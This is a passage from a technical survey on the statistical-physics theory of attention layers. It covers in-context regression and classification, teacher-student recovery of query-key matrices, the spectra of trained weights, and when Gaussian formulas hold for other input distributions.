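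For a fixed total variance and $\tau>1$, the error is therefore lowest when all test rules point along the top eigenvector of $C$, not when they follow the training distribution. Training on a distribution other than the test distribution can also reduce the error. Letey and colleagues compared covariances whose eigenvalues fall off as a power of their rank. With few training rules, the error was lower when the eigenvalues fell more steeply in training than at test, because the layer learned the most important directions well instead of learning all of them poorly. This advantage shrank as the number of training rules grew. For badly aligned test rules, adding training rules could increase the error.

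They also trained a two-layer softmax transformer with MLPs on prompts with $d=20$ and tested it on many covariances $C'$. The term $\mathrm{tr}(C'\mathcal K)/d$ had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the test errors, but the simpler measure $\mathrm{tr}(C'C^{-1})/d$ reached 0.96. The experiment therefore supports the idea that alignment matters in softmax transformers, but it only weakly tests the finite-data corrections that distinguish $\mathcal K$ from $C^{-1}$.

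### A nonlinear target counts as a linear one plus noise

The linear layer can also face labels of the form $y=f(w^\top x)+\text{noise}$, known as single-index targets. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, write $f$ as a sum $\sum_m a_mh_m$ of Hermite polynomials. These polynomials are uncorrelated and have variance 1 when their argument is a standard Gaussian, as $w^\top x$ nearly is for large $d$. If $a_1\ne0$, the error equals that for the linear target $a_1w^\top x$ with noise of variance

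$$\rho+\sum_{m\neq1}a_m^2 .$$

Take $f(x)=x+x^3$. The first and third Hermite polynomials are $h_1=x$ and $h_3=(x^3-3x)/\sqrt6$, so

$$x+x^3=4x+(x^3-3x)=4h_1+\sqrt6\,h_3 .$$

The linear part accounts for 16 of the total variance of 22, and the rest acts as noise of variance 6. Its coefficient is 4 instead of 1 because $x^3$ is correlated with $x$. Dividing the labels by 4 gives the standard linear task with $\rho=6/16=0.375$. For $L=2d$ and unlimited training prompts, the layer leaves 57% of the label variance unexplained, compared with 33% for a noiseless linear target. At least $6/22=27\%$ remains unexplained no matter how much data there is.

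The layer loses the nonlinear part in two places. It summarises the examples as $\sum_iy_ix_i$, which on average points along $w$ with a length proportional to $a_1$. Its prediction is also linear in the query, so it could not reproduce that part even if it recovered $w$ exactly.

If $a_1=0$, as for $f(x)=x^2-1$, the summary contains no usable signal. The error is then the label variance multiplied by $1/(1-\tau)$ for $\tau<1$ and by $\tau/(\tau-1)$ for $\tau>1$, regardless of the prompt length or the number of rules. Always predicting zero would give a lower error. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with a sine target and $d=64$ match it.

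Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, remove the second limitation by applying a trained one-dimensional function to the layer's output. Their inputs lie on a sphere, which makes no difference here when $d$ is large. With unlimited prompts and rules, no label noise, and coefficients $c_m$ scaled so that their squares add up to one, the unexplained share is

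$$1-\sum_{m\ge1}c_m^2\,r^m,\qquad r=\frac{c_1^2}{c_1^2+d/L}.$$

For $x+x^3$ this gives:

| Prompt length | Linear attention | With trained output function |
|---|---|---|
| $L=2d$ | 57% | 51% |
| $L=20d$ | 32% | 10% |
| endless | 27% | 0% |

The output function helps little in short prompts because the estimate of $w^\top x_q$ that it transforms is still very noisy. The function also depends on the length of the training prompts. If test prompts have a different length, the amount of noise in the estimate changes and the function no longer fits, so a longer test prompt can give a larger error.

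Gu and colleagues compare this design with one that applies fixed polynomial features to the inputs before attention. Features of degree $m$ require on the order of $d^m$ examples per prompt, so the cubic part of $x+x^3$ would need about $d^3$. Polynomial features also increase the number of weights. For $d=32$ and a quadratic target, using 559 features moved the double descent peak from about 1,000 prompts to about 312,000. With 1.2 million prompts but only 24 rules, the polynomial version had slightly lower error on training rules (0.037 versus 0.046) but much higher error on new ones (0.66 versus 0.35). Gu and colleagues prove the formulas for prompt length, while their predictions for finite training data rely on the replica method and agree well with simulations.

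### Classification: scale, prompt noise and anisotropy

*In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that are 1 with probability $\sigma(\beta w^\top x)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, $w$ has length one and $x\sim N(0,I)$. A larger $\beta$ makes the labels less random. The linear layer outputs a number $R$, which gives the predicted probability $\sigma(R)$, and is trained with the logistic loss. For a query $x_q$, a perfect layer would output $\beta g$, where $g=w^\top x_q$.

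Let $A$ now be the trained $d\times d$ matrix that compares the query with $\frac dL\sum_iy_ix_i$. Two order parameters describe it, $p=\mathrm{tr}\,A$ and $s=d\,\|A\|_F^2$. For a test prompt of length $M$, the output has the same distribution as

$$R=p\,c_\beta\,g+\sqrt{\frac{s\,d}{2M}+(s-p^2)\,c_\beta^2}\;\,g',\qquad c_\beta=\mathbb E[g\,\sigma(\beta g)],$$

with an independent standard Gaussian $g'$. The factor $pc_\beta$ sets the scale of the prediction. The first term under the root is noise from the finite test prompt and disappears as $M$ grows. The second is zero only if $A$ is a multiple of the identity, and it comes from training on a finite number of prompts.

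More training prompts reduce the second kind of noise but do not always improve the predicted probabilities. The layer can move from underconfident to overconfident depending on the amount of data. Longer test prompts always reduce the classification error.

Logistic regression also has a different threshold from least squares. If some weights separate the two classes of training prompts perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so there is no finite solution without a penalty. For completely random labels this happens when $B<2d^2$, twice the number of weights. Informative labels are easier to separate, so longer prompts or a larger $\beta$ raise the threshold. The derivation is heuristic, but linear attention with fully trained key, query and value matrices gave nearly the predicted distribution of $R$. Softmax attention did not follow the formula. Its outputs varied less,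 and its loss was lower than the linear theory's at $\tau=5$ but higher at $\tau=20$.

### How the error changes during training

All these formulas describe the end of training. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, describe the whole of training for finite $d$, $L$ and $B$. They fix $V$ and train only $U$, by gradient flow on a given set of prompts with one rule each. The loss is then quadratic in $U$. Along an eigenvector of the loss's second-derivative matrix with eigenvalue $\nu$, the distance to the final weights shrinks like $e^{-\nu t}$. The plateaus of the previous section come from multiplying several trained weights together, so they do not appear here.

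For $d=10$ and $L=100$, Bai and Huang compared training sets of 10 and 100 prompts. With 10 prompts, the training loss fell close to zero while the test loss rose. With 100 prompts, both fell steadily. Bai and Huang describe this as a transition from memorisation to generalisation as task diversity grows. But every prompt has its own rule, so the number of rules grows with the number of prompts, and the transition corresponds to the threshold at $B=d^2$, not the one at $k=d$.

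The eigenvalues explain that threshold. In a simplified version without the squared-label feature or a ridge penalty, a fraction $1-B/d^2$ of them are exactly zero when $B<d^2$, and training never moves the weights in those directions. At $B=d^2=100$ none are zero, but the smallest is about $10^{-7}$. Training eventually moves the weights far in the corresponding direction, which causes the peak in test error, but this takes a time of about $10^7$, so stopping much earlier avoids most of the peak.

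## Recovering a hidden attention matrix from examples

The learning curves for in-context regression are exact because training linear attention with merged weights is ridge regression. Training a softmax layer isn't ridge regression, but exact error formulas are still possible if another attention layer produces the labels. In this teacher-student method, the experimenter gives one layer (the teacher) random weights, records its outputs on Gaussian prompts, and fits a second layer (the student) to those outputs. The teacher stays the same in every prompt, unlike the rule in in-context regression. If both layers have the same form, the student could reach zero error, and its actual error shows how well it has recovered the teacher's query-key matrix.

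### Why a few numbers determine the error

The studies in this section mostly tie keys and queries, which means that $Q=K$ and $U=K^\top K$. Such a $U$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. In the simplest case $K$ has a single row $k$, and the logit between two tokens is $(k^\top x_i)(k^\top x_j)/d$. The teacher uses $k_*$ in the same way. For a new token $x\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)$, the projections on the two vectors are jointly Gaussian:

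$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\begin{pmatrix}k^\top x\\ k_*^\top x\end{pmatrix}\sim N\left(0,\;\frac{\sigma^2}{d}\begin{pmatrix}\|k\|^2 & k^\top k_*\\ k^\top k_* & \|k_*\|^2\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

These projections determine the attention weights of both layers. In high dimension, the tokens of a prompt are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. If both layers output weighted averages of the tokens, the squared difference between their outputs per coordinate is therefore $\sigma^2$ times the squared difference between their attention weights. The test error then depends on the $2d$ weights only through two lengths and one overlap, the order parameters. For other token distributions, these three numbers would determine the covariance of the projections but not necessarily their whole distribution.

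This reasoning works only for new prompts, because the trained $k$ depends on the training prompts and its projections of those tokens are no longer Gaussian. To find the order parameters after training, researchers use either the replica method or approximate message passing (AMP). AMP is an iterative algorithm for estimating the hidden weights, and in high dimension a small set of equations tracks its order parameters from step to step. AMP can be designed so that its fixed points are the points where the gradient of the training loss is zero. The same equations then describe the possible end points of gradient descent.

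### A switch from position to content

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, used this approach to study when attention relies on the position of a token and when on its content. In their main example, a prompt has two tokens from $N(0,I/4)$, and the teacher averages them with the weights

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{Xk_*k_*^\top X^\top}{d}\Big)+\omega\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

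where the rows of $X$ are the tokens. The first part depends on the tokens' content. The second gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other, whatever they contain. The student is a softmax layer with one trainable vector $k$ and the identity as its value matrix. It can tell the positions apart because a fixed vector $p$, the positional encoding, is added to the first token and subtracted from the second. Cui and colleagues train $k$ on squared error with a ridge penalty and let the number of prompts $B$ grow in proportion to $d$.

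Cui and colleagues found two relevant solutions of the equations, a positional one in which $k$ overlaps with $p$ but not with $k_*$, and a semantic one in which $k$ overlaps with $k_*$ but not with $p$. The positional solution has the lower training loss below a critical ratio $B/d$, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it, so the best-fitting student changes abruptly from one mechanism to the other. They computed the critical ratio numerically as a function of $\omega$. It rises with $\omega$ because the content-based part of the labels becomes weaker and takes more data to detect. For $\omega=0.3$ and $d=1000$, gradient descent reached overlaps and test errors that agreed well with the theory, and the test error dropped noticeably at the switch.

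Cui and colleagues also trained a purely positional model for comparison, with a $2\times2$ matrix of attention weights that is the same for every prompt. With only four parameters, it quickly learns the teacher's average attention weights. For $\omega=0.3$, their formulas give about 0.57 for a token's weight on itself and 0.43 for its weight on the other token. These fixed weights leave about 1.6% of label variance unexplained, so content matters little in this example even though the switch is sharp.

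Below the critical ratio, the attention student does worse than the fixed matrix, partly because its weights still vary with the tokens' content in a way unrelated to the teacher. Above the critical ratio, the student can do better, but sometimes only with more data. In every setting tested, it overtook the fixed matrix at or above the critical ratio.

The theory identifies the lowest point of the training loss, which gradient descent may not find. Cui and colleagues reached the two minima in their main experiments by starting training at $p$ or at $k_*$, and starting at $k_*$ requires knowing the answer. From random starts, training could end in either minimum or get stuck in another. The formulas also lack a complete proof. Their derivation assumes that AMP converges, and the usual proof techniques fail because the loss is not convex. A separate replica calculation gives the same equations.

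A small transformer with an MLP can also learn either of two such mechanisms. Cui and colleagues trained one to count how often each symbol occurs in a string of 15 symbols. By freezing some weights at zero during training, they obtained one solution whose attention hardly depended on the symbols and another in which identical symbols attended to each other. Both were about 99.9% accurate, and both changed little when they then trained all the weights. This shows that both solutions are stable, but not that more data would cause a switch between them.

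### Sequence multi-index models and deeper attention

The reduction to a few projections also works for several layers. Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, study labels of the form

$$y=g\Big(\frac{K_*x_1}{\sqrt d},\dots,\frac{K_*x_L}{\sqrt d}\Big),$$

where $K_*$ has a fixed number of rows as $d$ grows. This is a sequence multi-index model. The function $g$ can be complicated, but it depends on each token only through a few projections.

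A stack of tied softmax layers without MLPs or trainable value matrices has this form. Each layer replaces each token with a weighted sum of the tokens, so the projections used in the next layer are the same weighted sums of the original tokens' projections. Stacking the key matrices of all layers vertically gives $K_*$, and $g$ contains all the softmax operations.

Troiani and colleagues analyse the Bayes-optimal estimator rather than a student trained by gradient descent. This estimator uses $g$ and the distribution of the teacher's weights, and averages the predictions of all weights compatible with the data. No other method has a lower expected error, but computing this average directly is usually infeasible in high dimension. They state a theorem for the estimator's error and outline its proof, and they give another result for the error of AMP. AMP is provably optimal among first-order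 methods, which include gradient descent.

The main example has two layers with one key vector each, two tokens per prompt and a residual connection. The label is the second layer's attention matrix. Approximate message passing (AMP) learns nothing useful with fewer than about $0.14d$ prompts. Above that threshold it begins to recover the second layer, and above about $0.79d$ prompts it begins to recover the first layer too. For $d=1000$, the thresholds are about 140 and 790 prompts.

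Flipping the sign of a key vector changes no label, so AMP stays at the zero estimate unless it starts with a small hint about the weights. The thresholds mark where an arbitrarily small hint starts to grow. Starting with a large hint did not change the final error, which suggests that AMP attains the Bayes optimum here.

Troiani and colleagues also trained a student with stochastic gradient descent on $15d$ prompts, reusing each batch for three steps. It again learned the second layer first, and the first only once the second was almost perfect. This experiment doesn't show that gradient descent can succeed with as few prompts as AMP. In a three-layer model, AMP learned the last layer first and the other two together.

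On real text, the layers still learned one after the other, but in the reverse of the order the Gaussian model predicted. The researchers trained two attention layers with a fully connected output layer to classify questions, using token vectors from the pretrained language model BERT. Since this task has no teacher, they compared the weights during training with their final values, and found that the first layer settled first.

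### Hidden matrices with rank proportional to the dimension

In these models the rank of $U$ stays fixed while $d$ grows. In the original transformer it can be as high as $d/8$, so a rank proportional to $d$ may be a better description. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, introduced a model that allows it. The labels in an attention-indexed model are a function of the teacher's logits,

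$$h_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top U_*x_j-\delta_{ij}\,\mathrm{tr}\,U_*}{\sqrt d},\qquad x_i\sim N(0,I),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Without the subtraction, a token's logit with itself would grow like $\sqrt d$, and every token would attend only to itself.

Each logit is a sum of contributions from many eigenvectors of $U_*$, so the logits are nearly Gaussian when $d$ is large. With a single key vector, each logit is instead a product of two Gaussians. The order parameters become $\mathrm{tr}(U^2)/d$, which measures the size of the student's matrix $U$, and $\mathrm{tr}(UU_*)/d$, which measures its overlap with the teacher's matrix $U_*$.

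The required number of prompts now grows like $d^2$ instead of $d$. If the label is the whole softmax attention matrix, without noise, and $U_*$ has rank $r$, the Bayes-optimal estimator recovers $U_*$ exactly once

$$\frac{B}{d^2}>\frac{2}{L^2+L-2}\left(\frac rd-\frac{r^2}{2d^2}\right)$$

for $r<d$. For $r\ge d$, the bracket is replaced by $\frac12$. With two tokens per prompt and $r=d/2$, the threshold is $0.1875\,d^2$, or 1,875 prompts for $d=100$.

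The formula agrees with a count of unknowns and equations. A symmetric matrix of rank $r$ has about $rd-r^2/2$ free parameters. A prompt has $L(L+1)/2$ different logits, but adding the same constant to all of them leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Each label therefore gives $(L^2+L-2)/2$ equations, one fewer than the number of different logits.

The threshold is the same for any finite logit scale. But if the teacher uses hardmax, the label identifies only the token with the highest logit. For two tokens per prompt, the error in $U_*$ then stays positive for every finite $B/d^2$ and falls roughly in proportion to $d^2/B$. If the rank is far below $d$, the Bayes-optimal estimator does no better than guessing until it has about $0.563\,rd$ prompts.

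These results come from the replica method. Boncoraglio and colleagues also derive an AMP algorithm that reaches the optimum whenever the equations for the order parameters have a single solution. In simulations with two and three tokens per prompt, AMP's error was close to the predicted error.

Boncoraglio and colleagues compared this with a student trained by the Adam optimiser, whose key matrix had the same number of rows as the teacher's. A single training run had a higher error than the optimum, but averaging the final $U$ over many random starts brought the error close to it. Both versions seemed to recover $U_*$ exactly at the Bayes-optimal threshold, and there is no explanation for this yet.

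### What weight decay recovers

A practitioner usually does not know the rank of the hidden matrix. In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) therefore study a student whose key matrix may have more rows than necessary, trained with ordinary weight decay, $\lambda\|K\|_F^2$. This penalty equals $\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\,U$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the eigenvalues of $U$, so it favours a low-rank $U$, much as a penalty on absolute values favours sparse coefficients in regression. Once the key matrix has enough rows, adding more changes neither the training error nor the test error.

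For noiseless labels, two tokens per prompt and vanishing penalties, the formulas of the two studies give the following numbers of prompts for exact recovery, as fractions of $d^2$:

| Rank of $U_*$ | Bayes-optimal estimator | Keys trained with weight decay | $U$ trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01d$ | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.25 |
| $0.1d$ | 0.048 | 0.079 | 0.25 |
| $0.5d$ | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
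| $d$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At rank $d/2$, the student needs 13% more prompts than the Bayes-optimal estimator. As $r/d$ goes to zero, it needs three times as many, because it has to find the low rank from the data.

The last column is for a student that trains a symmetric $U$ as one matrix, with a penalty on its squared entries. This student does not benefit from a low rank and needs one equation for each of about $d^2/2$ unknowns. In a test with noisy labels and $r=0.05d$, it had a higher error than the student with trained keys at every sample size, even with the best penalty for each. Training $U$ directly, as many proofs do, can therefore require much more data, at least with this penalty.

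Exact recovery is impossible with noisy labels, and the interpolation threshold, the largest number of prompts that the student can fit perfectly, becomes important. For two tokens per prompt, it lies between $d^2/8$, when noise dominates the labels, and $d^2/4$. It can be as low as $d^2/8$ because $U=K^\top K$ cannot have negative eigenvalues, so about half of its degrees of freedom do not help fit pure noise. Unless weight decay is strong, the test error peaks near this threshold, as it does for in-context regression.

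Boncoraglio and colleagues support their error formulas with a proof sketch, not a full proof. The sketch replaces the products $x_ix_j^\top$ of token vectors with independent Gaussian matrices, a step they do not prove. It also needs a stability condition, which they checked numerically for the cases they plotted. The formulas describe the global minimum of a non-convex loss, and there is no proof that training reaches it. In simulations with $d=100$, however, the training and test errors from Adam closely matched the predictions, even though training did not start near the teacher.

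### The singular values of the trained matrix

The same theory predicts all the singular values of the trained query-key matrix, which are also its eigenvalues because keys and queries are tied. In the high-dimensional limit they have the same distribution as the eigenvalues of

$$\eta\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(U_*+\delta Z-\epsilon I\big).$$

Here $Z$ is a symmetric Gaussian matrix with eigenvalues between −2 and 2, and ReLU acts on the eigenvalues. Training thus has the same effect on the spectrum as adding noise of size $\delta$ to the teacher's matrix, lowering every eigenvalue by $\epsilon$, setting the negative ones to zero and rescaling the rest by $\eta$. The added noise comes from limited data and noisy labels, and the shift $\epsilon$ comes from weight decay.

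If $U_*$ has only a few large eigenvalues, the result is easy to read. Noise alone produces a continuous bulk of eigenvalues that ends at $\eta(2\delta-\epsilon)$. A teacher eigenvalue $s$ stands out from the noise only if $s>\delta$, and then appears near

$$\eta\Big(s+\frac{\delta^2}{s}-\epsilon\Big),$$

provided that this is positive. With $\eta=\delta=\epsilon=1$, the bulk ends at 1 and a teacher eigenvalue of 3 appears at 2.33. An eigenvalue of 0.8 leaves no separate trace.

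If the rank is $d/2$, the teacher's eigenvalues form a separate bulk. Boncoraglio and colleagues trained students with $d=200$ on between $0.05d^2$ and $40d^2$ prompts and found spectra that agreed with the theory. Many singular values were zero. With the most data, the nonzero ones split into two groups, one for directions learned from the teacher and one for noise.

### Power-law spectra and power-law errors

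In large language models, the loss often falls as a power of the amount of training data. Boncoraglio and colleagues obtain such a law by giving the teacher the eigenvalues $s_i=\sqrt d\,i^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma>\frac12$. The noise level $\delta$ is of order $d/\sqrt B$, so the student can detect about the first

$$m\approx\Big(\frac Bd\Big)^{1/(2\gamma)}$$

directions. The error from the directions it misses is of order

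$$\frac1d\sum_{i>m}s_i^2=\sum_{i>m}i^{-2\gamma}\sim m^{1-2\gamma}\approx\Big(\frac Bd\Big)^{-1+\frac1{2\gamma}} .$$

The error in the directions it does find is of the same order. Each new direction appears abruptly, but the total error follows a smooth power law because there are many directions of different strengths.

For $\gamma=0.75$, with weight decay adjusted to the amount of data, the exponent is $-1/3$, so halving the excess error takes eight times as many prompts. With a larger fixed weight decay, the error can fall with exponent $-2/3$, but it starts higher because the penalty suppresses more of the weaker directions. Simulations with $d=200$ and noisy labels showed both exponents. If weight decay is very weak, fitting noise adds a term of order $(B/d^2)^{2/5}$ to the error for $d\ll B\ll d^2$, so more data can increase the error before the interpolation threshold. With far more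 than $d^2$ prompts, the excess error falls in proportion to $d^2/B$.

These rates have less theoretical support than the curves for $B$ proportional to $d^2$. They rest on the conjecture that the same formulas hold when $B$ grows at a different rate. The main evidence for this conjecture is agreement with simulations.

### Comparison with the spectra of real transformers

Other researchers had found that the query and key matrices of pretrained transformers, including the LLaMA language models, are approximately low-rank. Their singular values form a bulk with a few large outliers, and some of the spectra have heavy tails. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* reproduces these features and describes the agreement with the published measurements as qualitative. It does not fit $\eta$, $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ to the weights of any pretrained model.

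Such a fit would be difficult, because a pretrained head has no known teacher matrix, its keys and queries are separate, and its tokens are neither isotropic nor independent. The features are also not very specific, since many matrices made of noise plus a few strong directions have a bulk and outliers. The power-law tail appears in the model because the teacher's spectrum already follows a power law. The model therefore explains how training can pass such a tail on to the weights, but not why language would produce one.

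## Which results survive other input distributions

Many Gaussian formulas in the previous sections depend only on a few moments of the inputs, so some of them should also hold for other distributions. This is easiest to check for linear attention on regression prompts, where a short calculation gives the best weights for any inputs with a finite fourth moment.

### Why the lengths of the tokens matter

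The earlier derivation for Gaussian inputs also works for other inputs if we keep the fourth moment in its general form. With $S$ again as the sample covariance of a prompt's inputs, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2]=\frac{L-1}{L}\,\Sigma^2+\frac1L\,\mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top xx^\top\big],\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[S^2]^{-1}\Sigma .$$

Suppose that $\Sigma=I$ and that the last expectation is a multiple of the identity. Its trace is $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^4$, so the best weights are $A=I/G$ with

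$$G=1-\frac1L+\frac{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^4}{dL}.$$

The layer takes one gradient step of size $1/G$ and leaves a fraction $1-1/G$ of the label variance unexplained. Since $\|x\|^2$ always has mean $d$, $G$ depends only on how much the squared length varies from token to token.

For independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth moment $\kappa$ is called the kurtosis. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 1 for a random sign. Then $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^4/d=d+\kappa-1$ and

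$$G=1+\frac{d+\kappa-2}{L}.$$

Now let each token be a standard Gaussian vector times its own random number $r$, with $\mathbb{E}[r^2]=1$. In this case

$$G=1-\frac1L+\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^4]\,(d+2)}{L}.$$

The kurtosis of independent coordinates only adds to the dimension, while the fourth moment of a random scale multiplies it. For $d=20$ and $L=40$ the formulas give these values:

| Inputs with covariance $I$ | $G$ | Unexplained share | Unexplained share for $L=2d$ and very large $d$ |
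|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 1.475 | 32% | 33% |
| Gaussian | 1.525 | 34% | 33% |
| Independent coordinates, $\kappa=9$ | 1.675 | 40% | 33% |
| Gaussian times a random scale, $\mathbb{E}[r^4]=3$ | 2.625 | 62% | 60% |

Individual coordinates have kurtosis 9 in the last two rows. When the coordinates are independent, their fluctuations largely cancel within a token, so $\|x\|^2/d$ is close to 1 in high dimension. A random scale affects all coordinates of a token at once, so its fluctuations do not cancel. The multivariate Student distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy-tailed data, has $\mathbb{E}[r^4]=3$.

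An example with scale $r$ contributes to the sum $\sum_iy_ix_i$ in proportion to $r^2$, so a few long tokens can dominate the estimate. Training therefore gives the layer a smaller step, 0.38 instead of 0.66. The layer needs about 124 examples to match its accuracy on 40 Gaussian ones. Least squares would again make no error. Dividing each example's input and label by the length of the input, up to a constant, would give all tokens the same length, which would reduce the unexplained share to 32%.

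A layer trained on Gaussian inputs leaves 32% unexplained when tested on random signs, which matches a layer trained on random signs. It leaves 82% unexplained on the randomly scaled inputs. Student distributions with three or four degrees of freedom have an infinite fourth moment, so every nonzero $A$ has infinite expected error and the best layer always predicts zero.

The convergence proof of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also works for other input distributions. It uses the Gaussian assumption only to calculate $\mathbb{E}[S^2]$, and the rest of the argument holds for any finite value of this matrix if the initial weights are small enough.

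With separate rank-one keys and queries, the early growth rates $\lambda_j^2$ depend only on the covariance, so a random scale does not change the order in which the layer learns the principal directions. It does change the errors at the plateaus. For $x=r\,\Sigma^{1/2}g$ with $g\sim N(0,I)$, the earlier formula holds with

$$G_j=\Big(1-\frac1L\Big)\lambda_j+\mathbb{E}[r^4]\,\frac{2\lambda_j+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{L}.$$

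In the earlier four-dimensional example, $\mathbb{E}[r^4]=3$ would raise the final unexplained share from 14% to 34%.

### A test with four other distributions

*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* includes an experiment on a deeper model. Each input has the form $x_i=u_im+\text{noise}$, where $u_i$ is a hidden number for each example and $m$ is a vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The covariance $I+mm^\top$ therefore changes too, and no single attention layer can solve the task. The model stacks linear cross-attention layers and trains only one or two numbers. Queries come from an evolving state, while keys and values come from the original inputs.

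For infinitely long prompts, the training loss of this model depends on the data only through their second moments. The theory uses the Gaussian assumption to show that the best predictor is linear in the query and that softmax attention reduces to linear attention.

The experiment replaced the Gaussian hidden numbers and noise coordinates with random signs, uniform variables, Laplace variables and centred exponential variables, whose kurtosis ranges from 1 to 9. With 20 input dimensions, the test errors stayed close to the Gaussian ones at every prompt length and depth, apart from variation between training runs. As training prompts grew longer, the trained parameter in the one-parameter model also approached the same theoretical value under every distribution.

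All four alternatives have independent noise coordinates, and the calculation above shows that such noise is nearly harmless in high dimension. The experiment did not test tokens with a random scale, the change most likely to cause trouble.

### Sums of many weak coordinates

Softmax attention depends on the whole token distribution, not just a few moments. But if the coordinates of a token are independent, it can behave almost as if they were Gaussian, because a logit $a^\top x$ with $a=Uz$ is a sum of $d$ terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum is nearly Gaussian if no single term dominates.

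For an infinite prompt of random-sign tokens with $V=I$, the earlier one-dimensional result applies to each coordinate, so coordinate $j$ of the output is $\tanh a_j$, compared with $a_j$ for Gaussian tokens. If $d=20$ and the logits have standard deviation 1, spread equally over all coordinates, each $a_j$ is $\pm0.224$ and the output is 1.6% smaller than in the Gaussian case. If the standard deviation is still 1 but all the query's weight is on one coordinate, the output there is 0.76 instead of 1.

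The same reasoning underlies universality results for linear models, which predict from a score $\beta^\top x$. In these results, the number of samples $n$ usually grows in proportion to $d$. Because $\beta$ depends on the training data, a proof must show that the score of a new input is nearly Gaussian for every $\beta$ that training might produce.

### When a Gaussian can replace the data

Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, studied linear classifiers trained on random $\pm 1$ labels. They proved that a mixture of Gaussian clusters with equal covariances gives the same minimum training loss as a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the data. They also tested images of digits, clothing and everyday objects passed through fixed feature maps, and the measured training losses were indistinguishable from the Gaussian predictions.

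For squared loss without a penalty, this agreement requires no Gaussian argument. With $n>d$ samples, a linear model can fit only the part of the label vector that lies in a $d$-dimensional subspace. For random labels, this part contains on average a fraction $d/n$ of the vector's squared length. The remaining fraction $1-d/n$, which the model cannot fit, is the same for all inputs that span $d$ dimensions. The theorem is more informative for other losses, such as the hinge loss, but it covers only the training loss, and random labels have no relationship to the inputs for a model to learn.

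In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) considered labels that depend on the input through a fixed direction $\theta$. Using the replica method, they found that one Gaussian can replace a mixture if all clusters have the same covariance, $\theta$ is unrelated to the cluster means (as a randomly chosen direction would be), and both the loss and the rule that generates the labels are symmetric. The replacement fails if $\theta$ correlates even slightly with the cluster means, and it can fail if the clusters have very different covariances.

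Random scales are an example of clusters with different covariances. Each value of $r$ defines a cluster centred at zero with covariance $r^2I$, and mixing these clusters causes the large error in the table above.

Pesce and colleagues also compared their formulas with image data. Training errors followed the Gaussian predictions, but the labels came from random directions instead of the actual image classes. In-context regression is similar, since each prompt has a random rule unrelated to any structure in the inputs. When the task is to classify the clusters themselves, by contrast, the label depends directly on the cluster means.

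### When the shape of the data remains visible

In *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, Mai and Liao (2025) determined which parts of the data need to be Gaussian. In their model, each input is a combination of independent factors. A few informative factors have the form $ys_k+e_k$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $s_k$ is the signal strength and $e_k$ is noise. The other factors contain only noise.

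Mai and Liao prove that replacing the data with a Gaussian mixture that has the same class means and covariances leaves training and test performance unchanged if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The other factors may have any symmetric distribution with a finite fourth moment. A trained classifier gives each of these many factors little weight, so their combined contribution to its score is nearly Gaussian. It gives the informative factors much more weight, so the shape of their noise affects the distribution of the score.

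Suppose there is one informative factor with $s=1.5$ and its noise is a random sign. The factor is then 0.5 or 2.5 for positive examples and −0.5 or −2.5 for negative ones. A classifier that uses only the sign of this factor makes no mistakes. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, the same classifier would be wrong 6.7% of the time.

The choice of loss also matters. With squared loss, training on the original data or on the equivalent Gaussian mixture gives classifiers with the same error on any test set. Squared loss is the best choice for Gaussian classes, but Mai and Liao show that it no longer is when the informative factors are not Gaussian.

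In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between losses in regression. One example has 30 independent coordinates, each with a two-peaked distribution, and 50 training samples. With squared loss, Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance gave the correct test error, even though the scores were clearly not Gaussian. With a mixture of squared and absolute loss, the Gaussian prediction of the test error was wrong.

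For a given linear predictor and a linear target, the expected squared error on a new input depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs. The expected absolute error also depends on the shape of the input distribution.

More generally, Yaakoubi and colleagues describe the score of a new input $x$ as

$$\hat\beta^\top x\approx\bar\beta^\top x+\text{independent Gaussian noise},$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average of the trained weights $\hat\beta$ over training sets. The score is therefore Gaussian exactly when $\bar\beta^\top x$ is. Their general error formulas rely on a conjecture that extends a comparison theorem for Gaussian data to other distributions.

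### What follows for trained attention

None of these theorems covers a trained attention layer. Linear attention with merged weights comes closest, since training it amounts to ridge regression. But its features are products of the query, the example inputs and their labels, so these features depend on each other even if the input coordinates are independent.

With unlimited training prompts, the fourth-moment calculation shows that in high dimension, any independent coordinates with variance 1 and a common finite kurtosis lead to the same error as Gaussian ones. The results for linear models make it plausible, but do not prove, that the learning curves of Lu and colleagues for a finite number of prompts also hold for independent non-Gaussian coordinates.

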